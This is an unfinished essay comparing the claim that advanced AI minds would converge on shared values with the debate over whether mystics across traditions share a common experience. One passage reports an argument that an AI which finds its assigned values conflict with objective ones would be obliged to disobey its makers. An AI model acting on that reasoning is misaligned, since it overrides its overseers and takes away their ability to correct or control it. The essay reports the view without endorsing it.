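# Testing claims that sufficiently advanced minds will converge on the same values

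## What is claimed, and why agreement among mystics is a useful comparison

The convergence claim is that sufficiently advanced minds, and artificial intelligences in particular, would end up with the same values even from widely different starting points. Some people who accept this prediction also hold that such agreement would be evidence that the values are correct. Scholars of religion have argued for over a century about a claim of the same form. Mystics in India, Persia and medieval Germany appear to report the same insight, and some readers conclude that the insight must be real.

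Both arguments infer from agreement among many witnesses that what they agree about is real. The American psychologist and philosopher William James stated the mystics' version in *Lectures XVI and XVII* of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). It says that mystics form a consensus, and that it would be odd if so unanimous a type of experience were altogether wrong. James rejected this as only an appeal to numbers, which he said has no logical force. That reply is probably too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism*, later philosophers, including C. D. Broad, thought that agreement between people of different places, times and traditions added to the evidence. How much it adds depends on how likely the witnesses were to agree even if they were wrong.

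The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that there are moral facts which advanced minds can discover, and then several advanced minds do agree about morality. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing under the hypothesis and a 30% chance otherwise, the ratio is 3, and the 10% should rise to 25%. Now suppose that the minds all learned from the same books, and so had an 85% chance of agreeing even with nothing to discover. The ratio drops to about 1.06, and the 10% becomes 10.5%. (The numbers are invented; only the size of the drop matters.)

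Shared framing is agreement that comes from common sources, training, vocabulary or questions rather than separate discovery, as when minds that read the same books agree. To rule it out, one would want witnesses from isolated lineages. A lineage is a line of minds or texts with a common source, and two lineages are isolated when neither has drawn on the other and they share no recent source.

### The parts of the convergence claim

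The advanced minds in these claims are usually superintelligences. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a superintelligence as an AI that "surpasses humanity in every way", and several chief executives have said they intend to build one. The values are final values, meaning what an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

That restriction matters because agents with different final values often agree on means, such as resources or cooperation. This is called instrumental convergence, and it is easy to mistake for moral agreement. For example, people who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfied preferences matter both favour good health, though neither value health for itself. The example comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether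 people in the far future will aim at what is good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most of the people who hold power would come to correctly identify which futures are good, and care enough to work towards them. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Their question is mainly about people with superintelligent advisers, so it covers fewer kinds of mind than the convergence claim. But their terms also separate three parts of that claim: agreement in moral belief, agreement in motivation, and agreement on what is correct.

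Minds can agree on a moral belief without being strongly motivated to act on it, and without the belief being correct. Many people believe that they ought to give more to charity and still don't. A world of minds could also share a morality, act on it wholeheartedly, and be wrong. Anyone who argues from agreement to truth therefore has to establish the agreement first, without assuming that the minds have agreed on the right thing, because that is the conclusion the argument is supposed to reach.

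Moral philosophers have long disputed whether moral belief brings motivation with it. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motive not to do it. Externalists hold that someone could come to believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If internalism is true, minds that converge on the same moral beliefs will also share some motivation, though perhaps very little.

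Convergence in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense also requires people to be motivated by doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be (philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*). Suppose Alice works to help the poor because she thinks this is the best thing to do. If she has this motivation, she would switch to something else on learning that it was better. If she is instead attached to helping the poor, and just happens to think it best, she would not follow an argument away from that cause.

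The claim also comes in different widths. The essay sets out three possibilities, all assuming good conditions for reflection:

1. Beings with different preferences almost never converge on the correct view and the motivation to act on it.
2. Humans generally converge with each other, while aliens and AIs generally do not converge with humans.
3. A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge with each other.

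The third is the closest to the convergence claim. The second is a common view and sounds like a sensible compromise, but Forethought's paper argues that it is less plausible than either of the others, because a very good future is a narrow target and shared human preferences are too loose to lead different people to the same one. Something independent of those preferences would have to lead them there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and it would presumably lead aliens and AIs there too. Overall, the paper considers widespread, accurate and motivational convergence unlikely.

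### Moral realism and the orthogonality thesis

People who expect convergence are often moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Some writers on AI use the term more loosely. *Moral realism and AI alignment* (Oesterheld, 2018) defines it roughly as the view that moral claims can be true or false. That definition would include views on which "stealing is wrong" is true because of the speaker's own preferences, and under such views different minds have no common moral truths to converge on.

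*Against Coercion* (2026) presents a strict version of the claim by comparing morality with mathematics. A correct proof leads to the same answer whether the mathematician is human, artificial or from another planet. If morality contains truths of this kind, people and AIs might come to agree about them. The paper calls this "a decent chance" rather than a certainty, because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how a human or an AI would discover them.

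So moral realism does not guarantee convergence, and minds could also end up with the same values for reasons that have nothing to do with moral facts. Readers who find moral realism confused can follow Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion and just try to predict whether beings from a wide variety of starting points would reach the same ethical views, or whether they would have to start close together.

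The main opposing idea is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and repeats his standard example of an AI whose overriding goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips. The paper rejects the thesis, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things and do not separate so cleanly.

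The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while the convergence claim, in its ordinary form, is about which values minds would in fact end up with. Someone could therefore consistently hold that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible and that the advanced minds people actually build will agree about morality. The two claims conflict directly only when the convergence claim rests on rationality itself. The essay *implications of moral realism on ai safety* argues that there are correct and incorrect things to want and that a perfectly rational agent would pursue only the correct ones, so the orthogonality thesis is false, or at least weaker than its supporters think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, explicitly denies this in his short statement of the thesis, which includes the clauses "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is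 false". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), to whom he addressed it, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

Relativists hold that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a culture or a set of attitudes. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that a superintelligence might amount to a moral culture of its own, with consistent values and norms that emerge from its training data and objectives, and that most humans might find its verdicts alien. For a relativist, disagreement between humans and such a mind would not show that either side was mistaken.

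### Why it matters in practice

AI alignment is, roughly, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. If sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the right values and act on them, much of this work looks unnecessary, because it would be enough to make the mind intelligent. Forethought argues that, if convergence were complete, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because the dictator would work out what is valuable and come to want it. Forethought also reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed this.

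Yudkowsky once reasoned in much the same way about AI. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs his argument from 1997. He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome has zero value, so that possibility drops out of the calculation and one may as well act as if life has meaning. He thought humans needed a superintelligence to find that meaning because they had failed to find it themselves. When he considered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he answered that either this would be the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do. He concluded that he should press ahead at full speed.

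He now calls this an error and attributes it to an assumption he had never written down, that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* he says he spent several years trying to speed up AI before he saw that alignment "didn't come free".

Belief in convergence can also make careful specification of values look harmful. *Against Coercion* argues that an AI which discovered a conflict between its assigned values and the objective ones would be morally obliged to disobey its makers. People will either welcome that disobedience or see an AI out of control, depending on whether they trust the AI's discovery.

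Disbelief can also do harm, since a person who thinks no two kinds of mind converge might decide that the only way to a good future is to gain as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this with a rough calculation. Take someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplies it by a hundred over a lifetime. In a world without convergence, that person might raise the value of the future by about one part in a million of what total control would achieve. In a world with broad convergence, the same person could probably do more by slightly improving the odds that humanity survives or flourishes. So they think people should mostly act as if broad convergence holds. Their argument is about where effort does the most good, so it gives no reason to think convergence is likely.

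### What mystics are supposed to agree about

James proposed four marks of a mystical state and thought the first two were enough to call a state mystical. The first is ineffability, which means that the person finds no words that adequately describe the state. The second is noetic quality, which means that the state seems to the person to be one of knowledge, an insight into truths that ordinary reasoning does not reach. The other two marks are less sharp. Mystical states rarely last more than an hour or two, and the mystic often feels passive, as if a superior power had taken hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes visions, voices and telepathy from mystical experience because the person still confronts an object in them, whereas mystical experience loosens or removes the division between knower and known.

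In 1960 the philosopher Walter Stace drew a further distinction, between extrovertive and introvertive experiences. In an extrovertive experience the senses keep working, and the person perceives the world as one. James quotes the German writer Malwida von Meysenbug, who knelt by the ocean and felt earth, heaven and sea resound in a single harmony. In an introvertive experience sensory awareness fades. The English writer J. A. Symonds described trances in which space, time and sensation gradually disappeared until only "a pure, absolute, abstract Self" was left. Scholars use the term "pure consciousness event" for a reported state of being awake with no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. Symonds's trances do not qualify, because he still had a sense of self and felt frightened.

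The common core thesis is that mystical experiences share the same central features in every culture. Stace is its best-known defender. Perennialism is the stronger claim that mystical traditions share the same hidden doctrines about reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia associates this view with Aldous Huxley, Frithjof Schuon and Huston Smith. Constructivists reject both claims. They hold that a mystic's culture and beliefs shape the experience itself, not only the later report.

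The common core thesis could be true even if perennialism is false. A follower of Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, believes the mystical experience reveals that the self was always identical with the one reality, Brahman. As James read them, the great Spanish mystics saw union with God as more like an occasional miracle between two persons. Yet both might have felt the same thing. James thought the mystical feeling has "no specific intellectual content whatever of its own" and can combine with almost any philosophy that has a place for it.

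The convergence claim is more like perennialism than like the common core thesis, because it requires advanced minds to agree on particular values. Similar internal states, or a similar sense of having understood something, would not show this.

Agreement among mystics is a useful comparison because scholars have long studied what it proves and know many of the ways it can mislead. The course notes *C.D. Broad (1930)* describe one that Broad noticed. If a religion teaches that people can communicate with saints, its mystics will tend to see and talk with saints, and believers will then take these experiences as further evidence for the teaching. The same problem would arise if an AI learned its ethics from human writing and then reported that it had discovered human ethics.

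The comparison is about how evidence works, and does not imply that AI is mystical or that mystics are mistaken. Even if shared framing explained every report of union with God, the union might still be real, but the reports would be weak evidence for it. AI is easier to investigate because researchers can train a model again from scratch on different texts, whereas they cannot repeat a mystic's upbringing in a different tradition.

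## The case that mystics share a common core of experience

James is the usual starting point for the common core thesis, although he wavered on it. In the *Varieties* he wrote that Hindus, Sufis, Christians and Neoplatonists (followers of a late school of Greek philosophy) all report becoming one with the Absolute, or ultimate reality, and that this "eternal unanimity" ought to make a critic stop and think. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote a few pages later that the unanimity largely disappears when a broader range of mystics is considered. His list also leaves out Buddhism. Stace (1960), in *Mysticism and Philosophy*, suspected that James omitted it deliberately because the Buddhism he knew best has no God and no Absolute.

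Many readers take Aldous Huxley's *The Perennial Philosophy* (1945), an anthology of mystical writings with commentary, to argue that the religions share hidden doctrines. Taylor (2023), in *A New Day for Perennialism*, prefers the scholar Dana Sawyer's reading, that Huxley cared less about a universal religion than about an experience that people in many cultures have and that seems to them to give knowledge. That reading would put Huxley among the defenders of a common core.

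*Mysticism without concepts* (Gäb 2021) also defends a common core of experience without shared doctrines. Such a core is hard to establish because we know other people's experiences only through their descriptions, which are full of their beliefs. Stace devotes most of his case to getting around this problem.

### How Stace looked for the core

Stace thought that earlier writers had asserted a common core without checking for one. James listed four features of mystical states, the psychiatrist R. M. Bucke listed seven, and the Buddhist scholar D. T. Suzuki listed eight for Zen enlightenment. Stace could find no feature that was clearly on all three lists. He therefore started again, using reports from mystics of the major religions, famous mystics with no religious creed, such as the ancient philosopher Plotinus, and modern people, some of them unknown.

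He wanted modern reports because older mystics rarely tried to describe their mental states precisely. He usually quoted a terse old text and then filled in the detail from a modern one. This makes the old texts easier to follow, but some of the detail he attributes to them comes from the modern reports.

Before comparing the reports, Stace set aside visions and voices, because the most typical mystical states contain no sensory imagery. Many mystics would have agreed with him. John of the Cross, a sixteenth-century Spanish friar, warned the soul not to hold on to visions. In one of the Upanishads, ancient Hindu scriptures, visions of smoke and fireflies are only signs of the meditator's progress. Stace also set aside trances and violent emotion, which only some mystics experience.

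Stace then separated experience from interpretation. His example is a visitor to Madame Tussaud's who tries to shake hands with a wax policeman, then realizes the figure is wax. The visitor has interpreted one experience in two ways. Similarly, a mystic who speaks of an undifferentiated unity does little more than describe the experience, but one who speaks of union with the Creator of the universe adds a belief about where the world came from. Stace conceded that nobody may ever have a completely uninterpreted experience. He needed only the weaker claim that we can distinguish experience from interpretation, at least roughly.

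Stace's main comparison is between the Mandukya Upanishad and Jan van Ruysbroeck, a devout Catholic mystic of the fourteenth century. The Upanishad describes a fourth state beyond waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep, a "pure unitary consciousness" with no awareness of the world or of separate things. Ruysbroeck describes entering the inmost part of his spirit, free of images, and feeling nothing but the unity. Stace calls the two experiences identical point by point, and adds that Ruysbroeck had never heard of the Hindu one. The match is impressive, but Stace was comparing English translations. A modern Hindu swami helped translate the 1957 version of the Upanishad he used, so some of the resemblance in wording may come from the translators.

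From cases like these, Stace drew up one list for extrovertive experiences and one for introvertive experiences. Unity is the centre of both. In the extrovertive kind the person sees many things as one, and as somehow alive or conscious. In the introvertive kind only the unity is left, outside space and time. Five further features appear on both lists:

- a sense that the experience is of something real
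- joy, peace or blessedness
- a feeling of contact with something holy or divine
- paradox, such as a state that is empty and yet positive
- the mystic's own claim that words cannot describe it

Not every case has all five features. Stace uses Symonds to illuminate the Upanishad, but Symonds lacks two of them, since he disliked his trances and was unsure whether they or the ordinary world were real. Stace notices both gaps and calls them unusual. He also allows for borderline cases, such as Margaret Montague, who was on a hospital porch recovering from surgery when everything she saw became wildly beautiful to her, but who did not report that all of it was one. So his claim is about a central group of typical cases, which other cases resemble to varying degrees.

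### Witnesses who seem to disagree

Most Christian mystics describe union with God rather than an undifferentiated unity, and many insist that the soul remains distinct from God throughout. Stace argues that they had the same experience as other mystics and added the theism when they interpreted it. The obvious objection is that he could explain away any conflicting testimony this way.

Teresa of Ávila, the Spanish nun, is Stace's hardest Christian case because she never mentions an undifferentiated unity. Stace infers what she experienced from the writings of John of the Cross, her confessor, who worked with her to reform the Carmelite monasteries. Both of them spoke of union with God, and Stace finds it incredible that they could have meant different things and never noticed. John also describes how the mind must rid itself of images, thoughts and acts of will. Stace argues that if consciousness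 survives this, only an undifferentiated unity can be left. He concludes that John had the experience that the German mystic Meister Eckhart describes, and that Teresa therefore had it too. He thinks she didn't say so because she had no interest in abstract distinctions and no capacity for them.

This goes well beyond what Teresa wrote. It assumes that people who empty their minds find nothing there, but a Christian might empty the mind to make room for God. The shared phrase adds little support either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few Christians used the term "mystical union" before the modern era, and the classical Christian mystics usually meant a loving union of their wills with God's.

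Stace has a stronger case with Henry Suso, another medieval German mystic. Suso wrote that the spirit passes away into God, but then added that it does not do so wholly, because it is still a created thing. Stace takes the first statement as a report of Suso's experience and the second as something Church authority more or less dictated. Mystics certainly faced pressure of this kind. The authorities in Baghdad executed the Sufi mystic al-Hallaj in 922 for seeming to claim that he was identical with God, and the French mystic Marguerite Porete was burnt for heresy in 1310. Such pressure gave Suso a motive to add the qualification, but he may also have believed it.

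Buddhism poses a different problem, because Stace describes the introvertive experience as one in which the pure self emerges, and early Buddhist teaching denies that there is any such self. He answers that mystics experience only the unity, and that identifying it with the self is an inference. He considers the inference natural and justified, but says the Buddha declined to make it. He adds, correctly, that no surviving first-hand description shows that the Buddha's experience was different. But this means only that early Buddhism doesn't contradict Stace, not that it supports him. He also has to remove the self from the common core to include the Buddha.

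Two critics argued that the differences lie in the experiences themselves. R. C. Zaehner, a Catholic scholar of Eastern religions, held that experiences of a personal God are a separate type. Stace replied that Zaehner was wrong to infer different experiences from different beliefs. The philosopher Nelson Pike pointed out that Christian mystics divide union with God into distinct phases. These look more like stages in what the mystics felt than doctrine added afterwards, and Stace's account of a single empty state cannot accommodate them.

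The objection does not refute the common core thesis, but it reduces the number of mystics whose accounts support it. Some Upanishads, Plotinus, Eckhart, Ruysbroeck and several Sufis still describe a unity without distinctions in their own words, which is agreement across at least four traditions. That probably falls short of the agreement among mystics in general that Stace claimed.

### States with nothing in them

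The philosopher Robert Forman's defence of pure consciousness events could avoid much of this argument about interpretation. During such an event, a person would be awake with nothing in mind, not even a sense of self. Culture would have no content to shape, even if constructivists such as Steven Katz are right that it shapes other experiences. A Hindu's pure consciousness event therefore could not differ from a Christian's in the way that a vision of Kali differs from a vision of the Virgin Mary.

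The argument works only if such events happen. Forman's evidence includes Eckhart, who writes of a "forgetting" in which concepts and sense experience fall away, and the sixth-century Buddhist philosopher Paramartha, who wrote that our concepts condition everything we are aware of except the experience of emptiness. Both can be read in other ways. Eckhart may have meant that the mind loses its ordinary contents and fills with the being it shares with God. In Jewish mysticism, the word for "nothingness" refers to something full of divine reality. Mystics may also describe the goal of their practice as if they had fully reached it.

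A further objection is that nobody could remember a contentless state, because there was nothing to notice at the time. A meditator might remember sitting down and getting up, with a gap in between, but a spell of unconsciousness would leave the same gap. James held, in the Gifford Archives text of his lecture, that "some memory of their content always remains" after mystical states. This is also awkward for Forman, because a state with no content could not leave such a memory.

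Defenders have two replies. One relies on the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence. If coming out of a pure consciousness event reliably causes people to believe they had one, they may know that they did. This shows that such knowledge is possible, but to check whether the process is reliable, we would need another way to tell when these events occur, and we have little besides meditators' reports.

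The other reply is that people sometimes recall things they were not attending to. A meditator might realise afterwards that awareness had been present, though they were not attending to it at the time. This reply is more convincing, but it means that the state was not strictly empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that something has to remain, perhaps a sense of simplicity or of knowing, or the event would just be unconsciousness.

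Stace had already faced a similar doubt. The French psychologist Pierre Janet observed a mystic called Madeleine, who believed she stopped breathing during her ecstasies. Janet measured twelve breaths a minute and found she could recognise objects he put in her hand. J. B. Pratt, an American scholar of religion, used the case to suggest that mystics are wrong about how empty their minds are. Stace answered that sleepwalkers avoid tables without being conscious of them, so Madeleine might have responded to the objects without consciously perceiving them. He added that even if some faint imagery remained, it could hardly be what the mystic takes for God.

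That second answer helps Stace more than Forman. Stace needs only a strong resemblance between experiences, so a nearly empty state is enough for his argument. Forman needs the state to be completely empty, because culture could shape even a faint image or expectation.

More recent evidence comes from *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger draws on an international survey of meditators. He calls pure consciousness the "maximally simple form of consciousness". He suggests that it seems indescribable because people need a division between subject and object to describe anything, and that division is absent while the state lasts. They may still be able to describe the state afterwards, which makes the reports more usable than James's talk of ineffability implies. But meditators have often heard in advance what they are supposed to find, so a survey of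 them cannot by itself show that the state is independent of teaching.

Gäb defends a common core that does not require contentless states. He accepts that people interpret all their experiences through concepts, but argues that interpretation needs raw material to work on. That material could be the same in a Buddhist and a Christian, even though neither ever experiences it uninterpreted. We arrive at it only by abstracting from the experience when we reflect on it. The objection about memory does not apply to his version, because the whole experience has content and people can remember it. But nobody can observe the core directly, so Gäb relies on indirect evidence, such as the psychologist Ralph Hood's questionnaires, in which American Christians and Iranian Muslims gave similar patterns of answers.

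If pure consciousness events do occur, they are bound to be alike because they are completely empty, but for the same reason none of them contains an insight. Defenders can say that the insight comes afterwards, when the mystic reflects on the event. By then, however, the mystic is again thinking in the concepts of a particular tradition.

### Experiences without religious training

Taylor argues that people who belong to no tradition have mystical experiences, which should not happen if traditions produce them. He uses this to support a position he calls "soft" perennialism. He argues that a set of experiences recurs: intense wellbeing, heightened perception, a sense of connection or unity, love, a changed sense of identity and a feeling of revelation. He gives up the idea that religions teach the same things. The Buddhist goal of release from rebirth, for example, has little in common with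 everlasting life in heaven or hell.

Taylor gives four reasons for this. First, mystical experiences are similar across traditions and outside them. Second, different traditions describe a similar long-term process of "awakening", in which a person's awareness becomes steadily more refined and intense. Third, some people go through that process without a tradition to guide them. Fourth, children have mystical experiences, sometimes in secular societies, before their culture has had much chance to condition them. He also cites reports of mystical experiences in people who had been hostile to the subject.

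These cases count against the strongest form of constructivism, on which a mystic's religious background completely determines the experience, but they count less against the view that culture has some influence. Taylor considers whether a religious education or the experiences of relatives might explain his cases, and replies that such influences are unlikely to produce mysticism in sceptical modern societies. But people can pick up mystical ideas without any religious training. Stace himself thought that Wordsworth, whose poetry describes a presence that "rolls through all things", had probably never had a full mystical experience and could have absorbed the idea from literature. Someone who has read Wordsworth at school has likewise already met mystical ideas. Young children's experiences are better evidence, although adults recalling childhood experiences describe them in adult words.

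Taylor's common features also differ from Stace's. Heightened perception is near the top of Taylor's list, but perception has stopped in Stace's introvertive experience. So although Taylor's evidence supports the claim that similar experiences occur inside and outside religion, it gives little support to Stace's view that the empty unity is the centre of them all.

### From agreement to truth

A common core would not by itself show that mystics are in touch with something real. Stace thought C. D. Broad had stated the argument for this further claim most carefully. Broad had no obvious stake in it, since he said he had no religious belief and had never had a mystical experience.

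Stace quotes the version of this argument in Broad's 1953 book. Broad says that mystical experiences occur in all periods and among people of different races and traditions. He grants that the experiences differ considerably, and their interpretations even more, but thinks that all the experiences probably share some characteristics that set them apart from any other kind. He concludes that mystics "more likely than not" come into contact with some reality, or aspect of reality, that people do not meet in any other way.

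Broad sees no reason to suppose that this reality is personal. In *Religion, philosophy and psychical research*, he says that a person must think, feel and will, and must know that it is a mind. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not support the existence of the God that Teresa believed she had met.

Broad's 1930 article *The Argument from Religious Experience*, as summarised in a set of course notes, sets a stricter condition than the 1953 version. Mystics must agree in their experiences and also interpret them in much the same way. If they do, we should accept their claims unless we have a positive reason to think them deluded. Stace's evidence does not meet this condition, because his method depends on the interpretations being different. A defender of the common core therefore has to rely on the 1953 version, which has a vaguer conclusion.

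Gäb reaches a similar starting point through the philosopher Richard Swinburne's principle of credulity, which holds that what someone seems to perceive is probably so unless there is some special reason for doubt. Contradiction is one such reason. If three witnesses to a car crash give incompatible accounts, it is sensible to believe none of them for now. Gäb argues that a common core removes this reason for doubt, because mystics then contradict each other only in how they interpret their experiences. This is a fair defence of the experiences, but it gives up most of what the mystics said they had learned from them.

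In 1930 Broad also asked whether agreement among mystics is more like agreement among drunkards, microscopists or sighted people in a country of the blind. Drunkards agree that they see rats, but we disbelieve them because real rats would nibble the cheese and excite the cat. Mystics seldom claim anything that ordinary perception could contradict like this. Trained microscopists agree about things that other people cannot see, and we trust their instruments because we know enough optics. We have no comparable reason to trust meditation, and people who use the same methods would tend to have similar experiences whether or not those were accurate.

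Broad thought the third comparison had some merit. Blind people might come to trust talk of colour if sighted people kept telling them things they could later check for themselves. In his view, the founders of religions had done something similar in ethics by proposing ideals, such as loving one's neighbour, that other people later recognised as good. He thought this gave the founders' other claims some weight, but he was unsure how much. The check is weaker than the one in his story, because many of the people who recognised these ideals had grown up in the religions that taught them.

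Stace accepted most of the evidence that mystics agree, but he thought agreement could not establish truth. Everyone who crosses their eyes sees double, and people who take the drug santonin tend to see white things as yellow. By itself, agreement shows only that human beings have something in common that produces the experience. Stace counted an experience as objective when it also fit into an orderly pattern, which the rats a drunkard hallucinates do not. The introvertive experience is hard to test this way because it has no separate parts that could follow one another in order.

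## The case that traditions shape what mystics experience

Stace and Broad disagreed about what agreement among mystics proves, but both accepted that mystics agree about a good deal. The American philosopher Steven Katz disputed this in a 1978 chapter called "Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism". He argued that Hindu mystics have a Hindu experience and Christian mystics have a Christian one, rather than a neutral experience that they then describe in the terms of their own tradition. In his view, similar wording hides the difference. If he is right, there is no agreement from which to argue that what mystics say is true. According to Jason Blum, in *Zen and the Unspeakable God*, this kind of view has dominated theoretical work on mysticism since Katz's chapter.

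### Katz's argument

Katz begins from what he calls his single assumption: "There are NO pure (unmediated) experiences." He means that language, beliefs, memories and expectations enter into every experience as it happens. His later essay *The mystical is culturally relative* ties this to knowledge in general, on the grounds that the mind itself supplies concepts such as space, time and causality. Katz argues that mystics bring much more than these concepts, because before the experience they already belong to a tradition, know its scriptures and have nearly always had a teacher.

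The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his case against a common core as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mystic's conceptual scheme completely determines the nature and content of the experience.
2. Mystics from different traditions have pervasively different conceptual schemes.
3. Therefore no experience is common to different traditions.

The first premise claims far more than the assumption Katz started from. Someone who believes a wine is expensive may enjoy it more, and perhaps nobody ever tastes wine without some expectation, but the wine still affects what they taste. The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises either, because two different recipes can each completely determine how the bread turns out and still produce the same loaf. Katz also needs to claim that different schemes never produce the same experience.

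Constructivists disagree about how much culture shapes mystical experience. Moderate constructivists think a mystic's concepts structure the whole experience, but that the experience also contributes something of its own. Strong constructivists think culture completely determines whatever the mystic seems to learn. Katz is a strong constructivist, since he writes that a mystic's surroundings "over-determine" the experience. So is Robert Gimello, who in *Mysticism in Its Contexts* (1983) called mystical experience "simply the psychosomatic enhancement of religious beliefs and values". On that view, a nun who believes in the Trinity and then experiences it has felt her belief more intensely but learned nothing new.

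Hans Penner went further and argued that mystical languages cannot refer to the same reality, because reality is relative to a system of language. This would settle the dispute without any need to examine mystics' reports. The argument also seems too broad, since French and English speakers can talk about the same moon despite their different languages.

Moderate constructivism is much easier to defend than the strong form, but only the strong form contradicts the common core thesis. Gäb describes the common core as raw material that mystics of every tradition interpret through their own concepts, which is close to being a version of moderate constructivism.

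### Jewish mystics and union with God

Katz's best-known example is Jewish mystics, who seek *devekut*, or cleaving to God. Katz argued that because they are taught so firmly that God and his creatures are distinct, they rarely, if ever, lose themselves in God. Buddhists learn that there is no self to lose, and they aim at nirvana, which is not a relationship with anyone. Katz thought these were different experiences, not two descriptions of the same one.

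He took this picture of Jewish mysticism from the historian Gershom Scholem, who wrote that even in ecstasy the Jewish mystic almost always "retains a sense of the distance between the Creator and his creature". Scholars repeated this for decades. In *Kabbalah: New Perspectives* (1988), Moshe Idel drew on the texts of Kabbalah, the main tradition of Jewish mysticism, to argue that they describe union with God "no less frequently than in non-Jewish mystical writings". The thirteenth-century Kabbalist Abraham Abulafia wrote that in ecstasy "he and He become one entity". One of his disciples pictured the human being and God as two halves of a circle that join. Scholem's most detailed study of devekut omits Abulafia.

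Although Katz's example fails as a description of Jewish mysticism in general, tradition may still have had a lot of influence. Abulafia described the human mind turning into the "active intellect", which in medieval philosophy was a higher intellect that brings human thought to completion. According to Kavvanah's *Adam Afterman Interview* (2017), the scholar Adam Afterman regards this philosophical language of union as a break with earlier rabbinic Judaism. He finds no mystical union in the Zohar, the most famous Kabbalistic work, and places it closer to rabbinic ideals. If he is right, Kabbalists tended to report union when they had adopted a philosophical concept of it. This fits constructivism better than Katz's own version of the example did. It also fits Stace's view, because the philosophical Kabbalists may simply have had words for an experience that others had but didn't describe.

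Scholem, Katz's main authority on Jewish mysticism, once left open whether the Kabbalists experienced mystical union, a question Katz relied on him to settle. *«Unio Mystica» as a Criterion* (Idel, 2002) quotes Scholem's remark that the Kabbalists had to choose their terms to suit medieval Jewish theology, and that what they were describing "may or may not include a state of mystical union".

### Proudfoot on labels

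In *Religious Experience* (1985), Wayne Proudfoot sets out to examine the conditions under which people "label certain bodily or mental states religious" (reprinted in Law and Religion Forum's *Classic Revisited*, 2012). Someone whose heart pounds and whose skin tingles might attribute it to nerves at a job interview and to the Holy Spirit at a revival meeting. Proudfoot thinks that the label carries a belief about the cause, and that this belief is part of what makes the experience religious, so no experience is religious without it.

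Proudfoot drew on an experiment by the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer (1962). They injected some participants with epinephrine (adrenaline) and others with a placebo, then put them with an actor who behaved either euphorically or angrily. They expected the aroused participants to take their emotion from the situation. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) reports that the epinephrine groups were only "somewhat" more euphoric or angry than the placebo groups, and that the differences were at best borderline statistically significant. Schachter and a colleague then tried amusement, and again found no significant difference between epinephrine and placebo. Replication Index concludes that nobody ever had good evidence for the theory. Two inconclusive studies don't refute it, but they give Proudfoot little support. A theory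 about how people interpret a racing heart also may not tell us much about experiences that come after hours of sitting quietly.

Proudfoot's point about labels can be supported without the experiment. The philosopher William Forgie compares a mystic to someone who sees one of two identical twins. The person can't tell from the twin's looks which one it is, and likewise nothing in an experience could show that its object was God and not something else that felt the same. Pike disagreed, arguing from ordinary perception that an object's identity can be part of how an experience feels. Even if Pike is right about perception, it is hard to see how a mystic could rule out a lookalike.

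Proudfoot applied a similar analysis to ineffability, one of the features on Stace's list. He thought that people who call an experience ineffable are laying down a rule that no description may apply to it, rather than describing it, and that this rule keeps the experience mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that ordinary experiences can be ineffable too, since nobody can convey the taste of coffee to someone who has never had it. That is a fair defence of the mystics' honesty, but it doesn't help the common core thesis much, because two ineffable experiences can be very different, as the tastes of coffee and pineapple are.

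Labelling and construction are different processes, although both count against taking mystics' testimony at face value. Katz thinks culture shapes the experience from the first moment. Ann Taves, a scholar of religion who develops Proudfoot's approach, thinks people first have an experience that strikes them as special and only later, depending on circumstances, decide that it was religious or mystical. If she is right, people in different traditions could have the same initial experience.

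### Zaehner's three types

Zaehner, writing two decades before Katz, divided mystical experience into three types. In the "panenhenic" type, people feel one with the whole of nature. In the monistic type, they experience an undifferentiated unity outside space and time. In the theistic type, they encounter God and remain distinct from him. Zaehner fits neither camp, because on his account mystical experience has no single core but comes in far fewer kinds than there are traditions.

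Zaehner also ranked theistic experience above monistic experience, which he thought expressed a self-centred wish to be included in the ultimate. He was a Catholic, and the type he ranked highest was the Catholic one. Idel shows that his handling of Judaism had a similar slant. Scholem had denied that one early body of Jewish texts contained any mystical union, and Zaehner applied this to all of Jewish mysticism. This helped him present Christianity as the religion that combines Jewish prophecy with Hindu mysticism.

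Buddhist experiences were harder for him to classify. He called them monistic even though Buddhists explicitly rejected that description, and he later admitted that Zen did not fit his scheme. The basic idea that there are several recurring types still holds despite these problems, but there is no strong reason to think there are exactly three.

### Do the premises hold?

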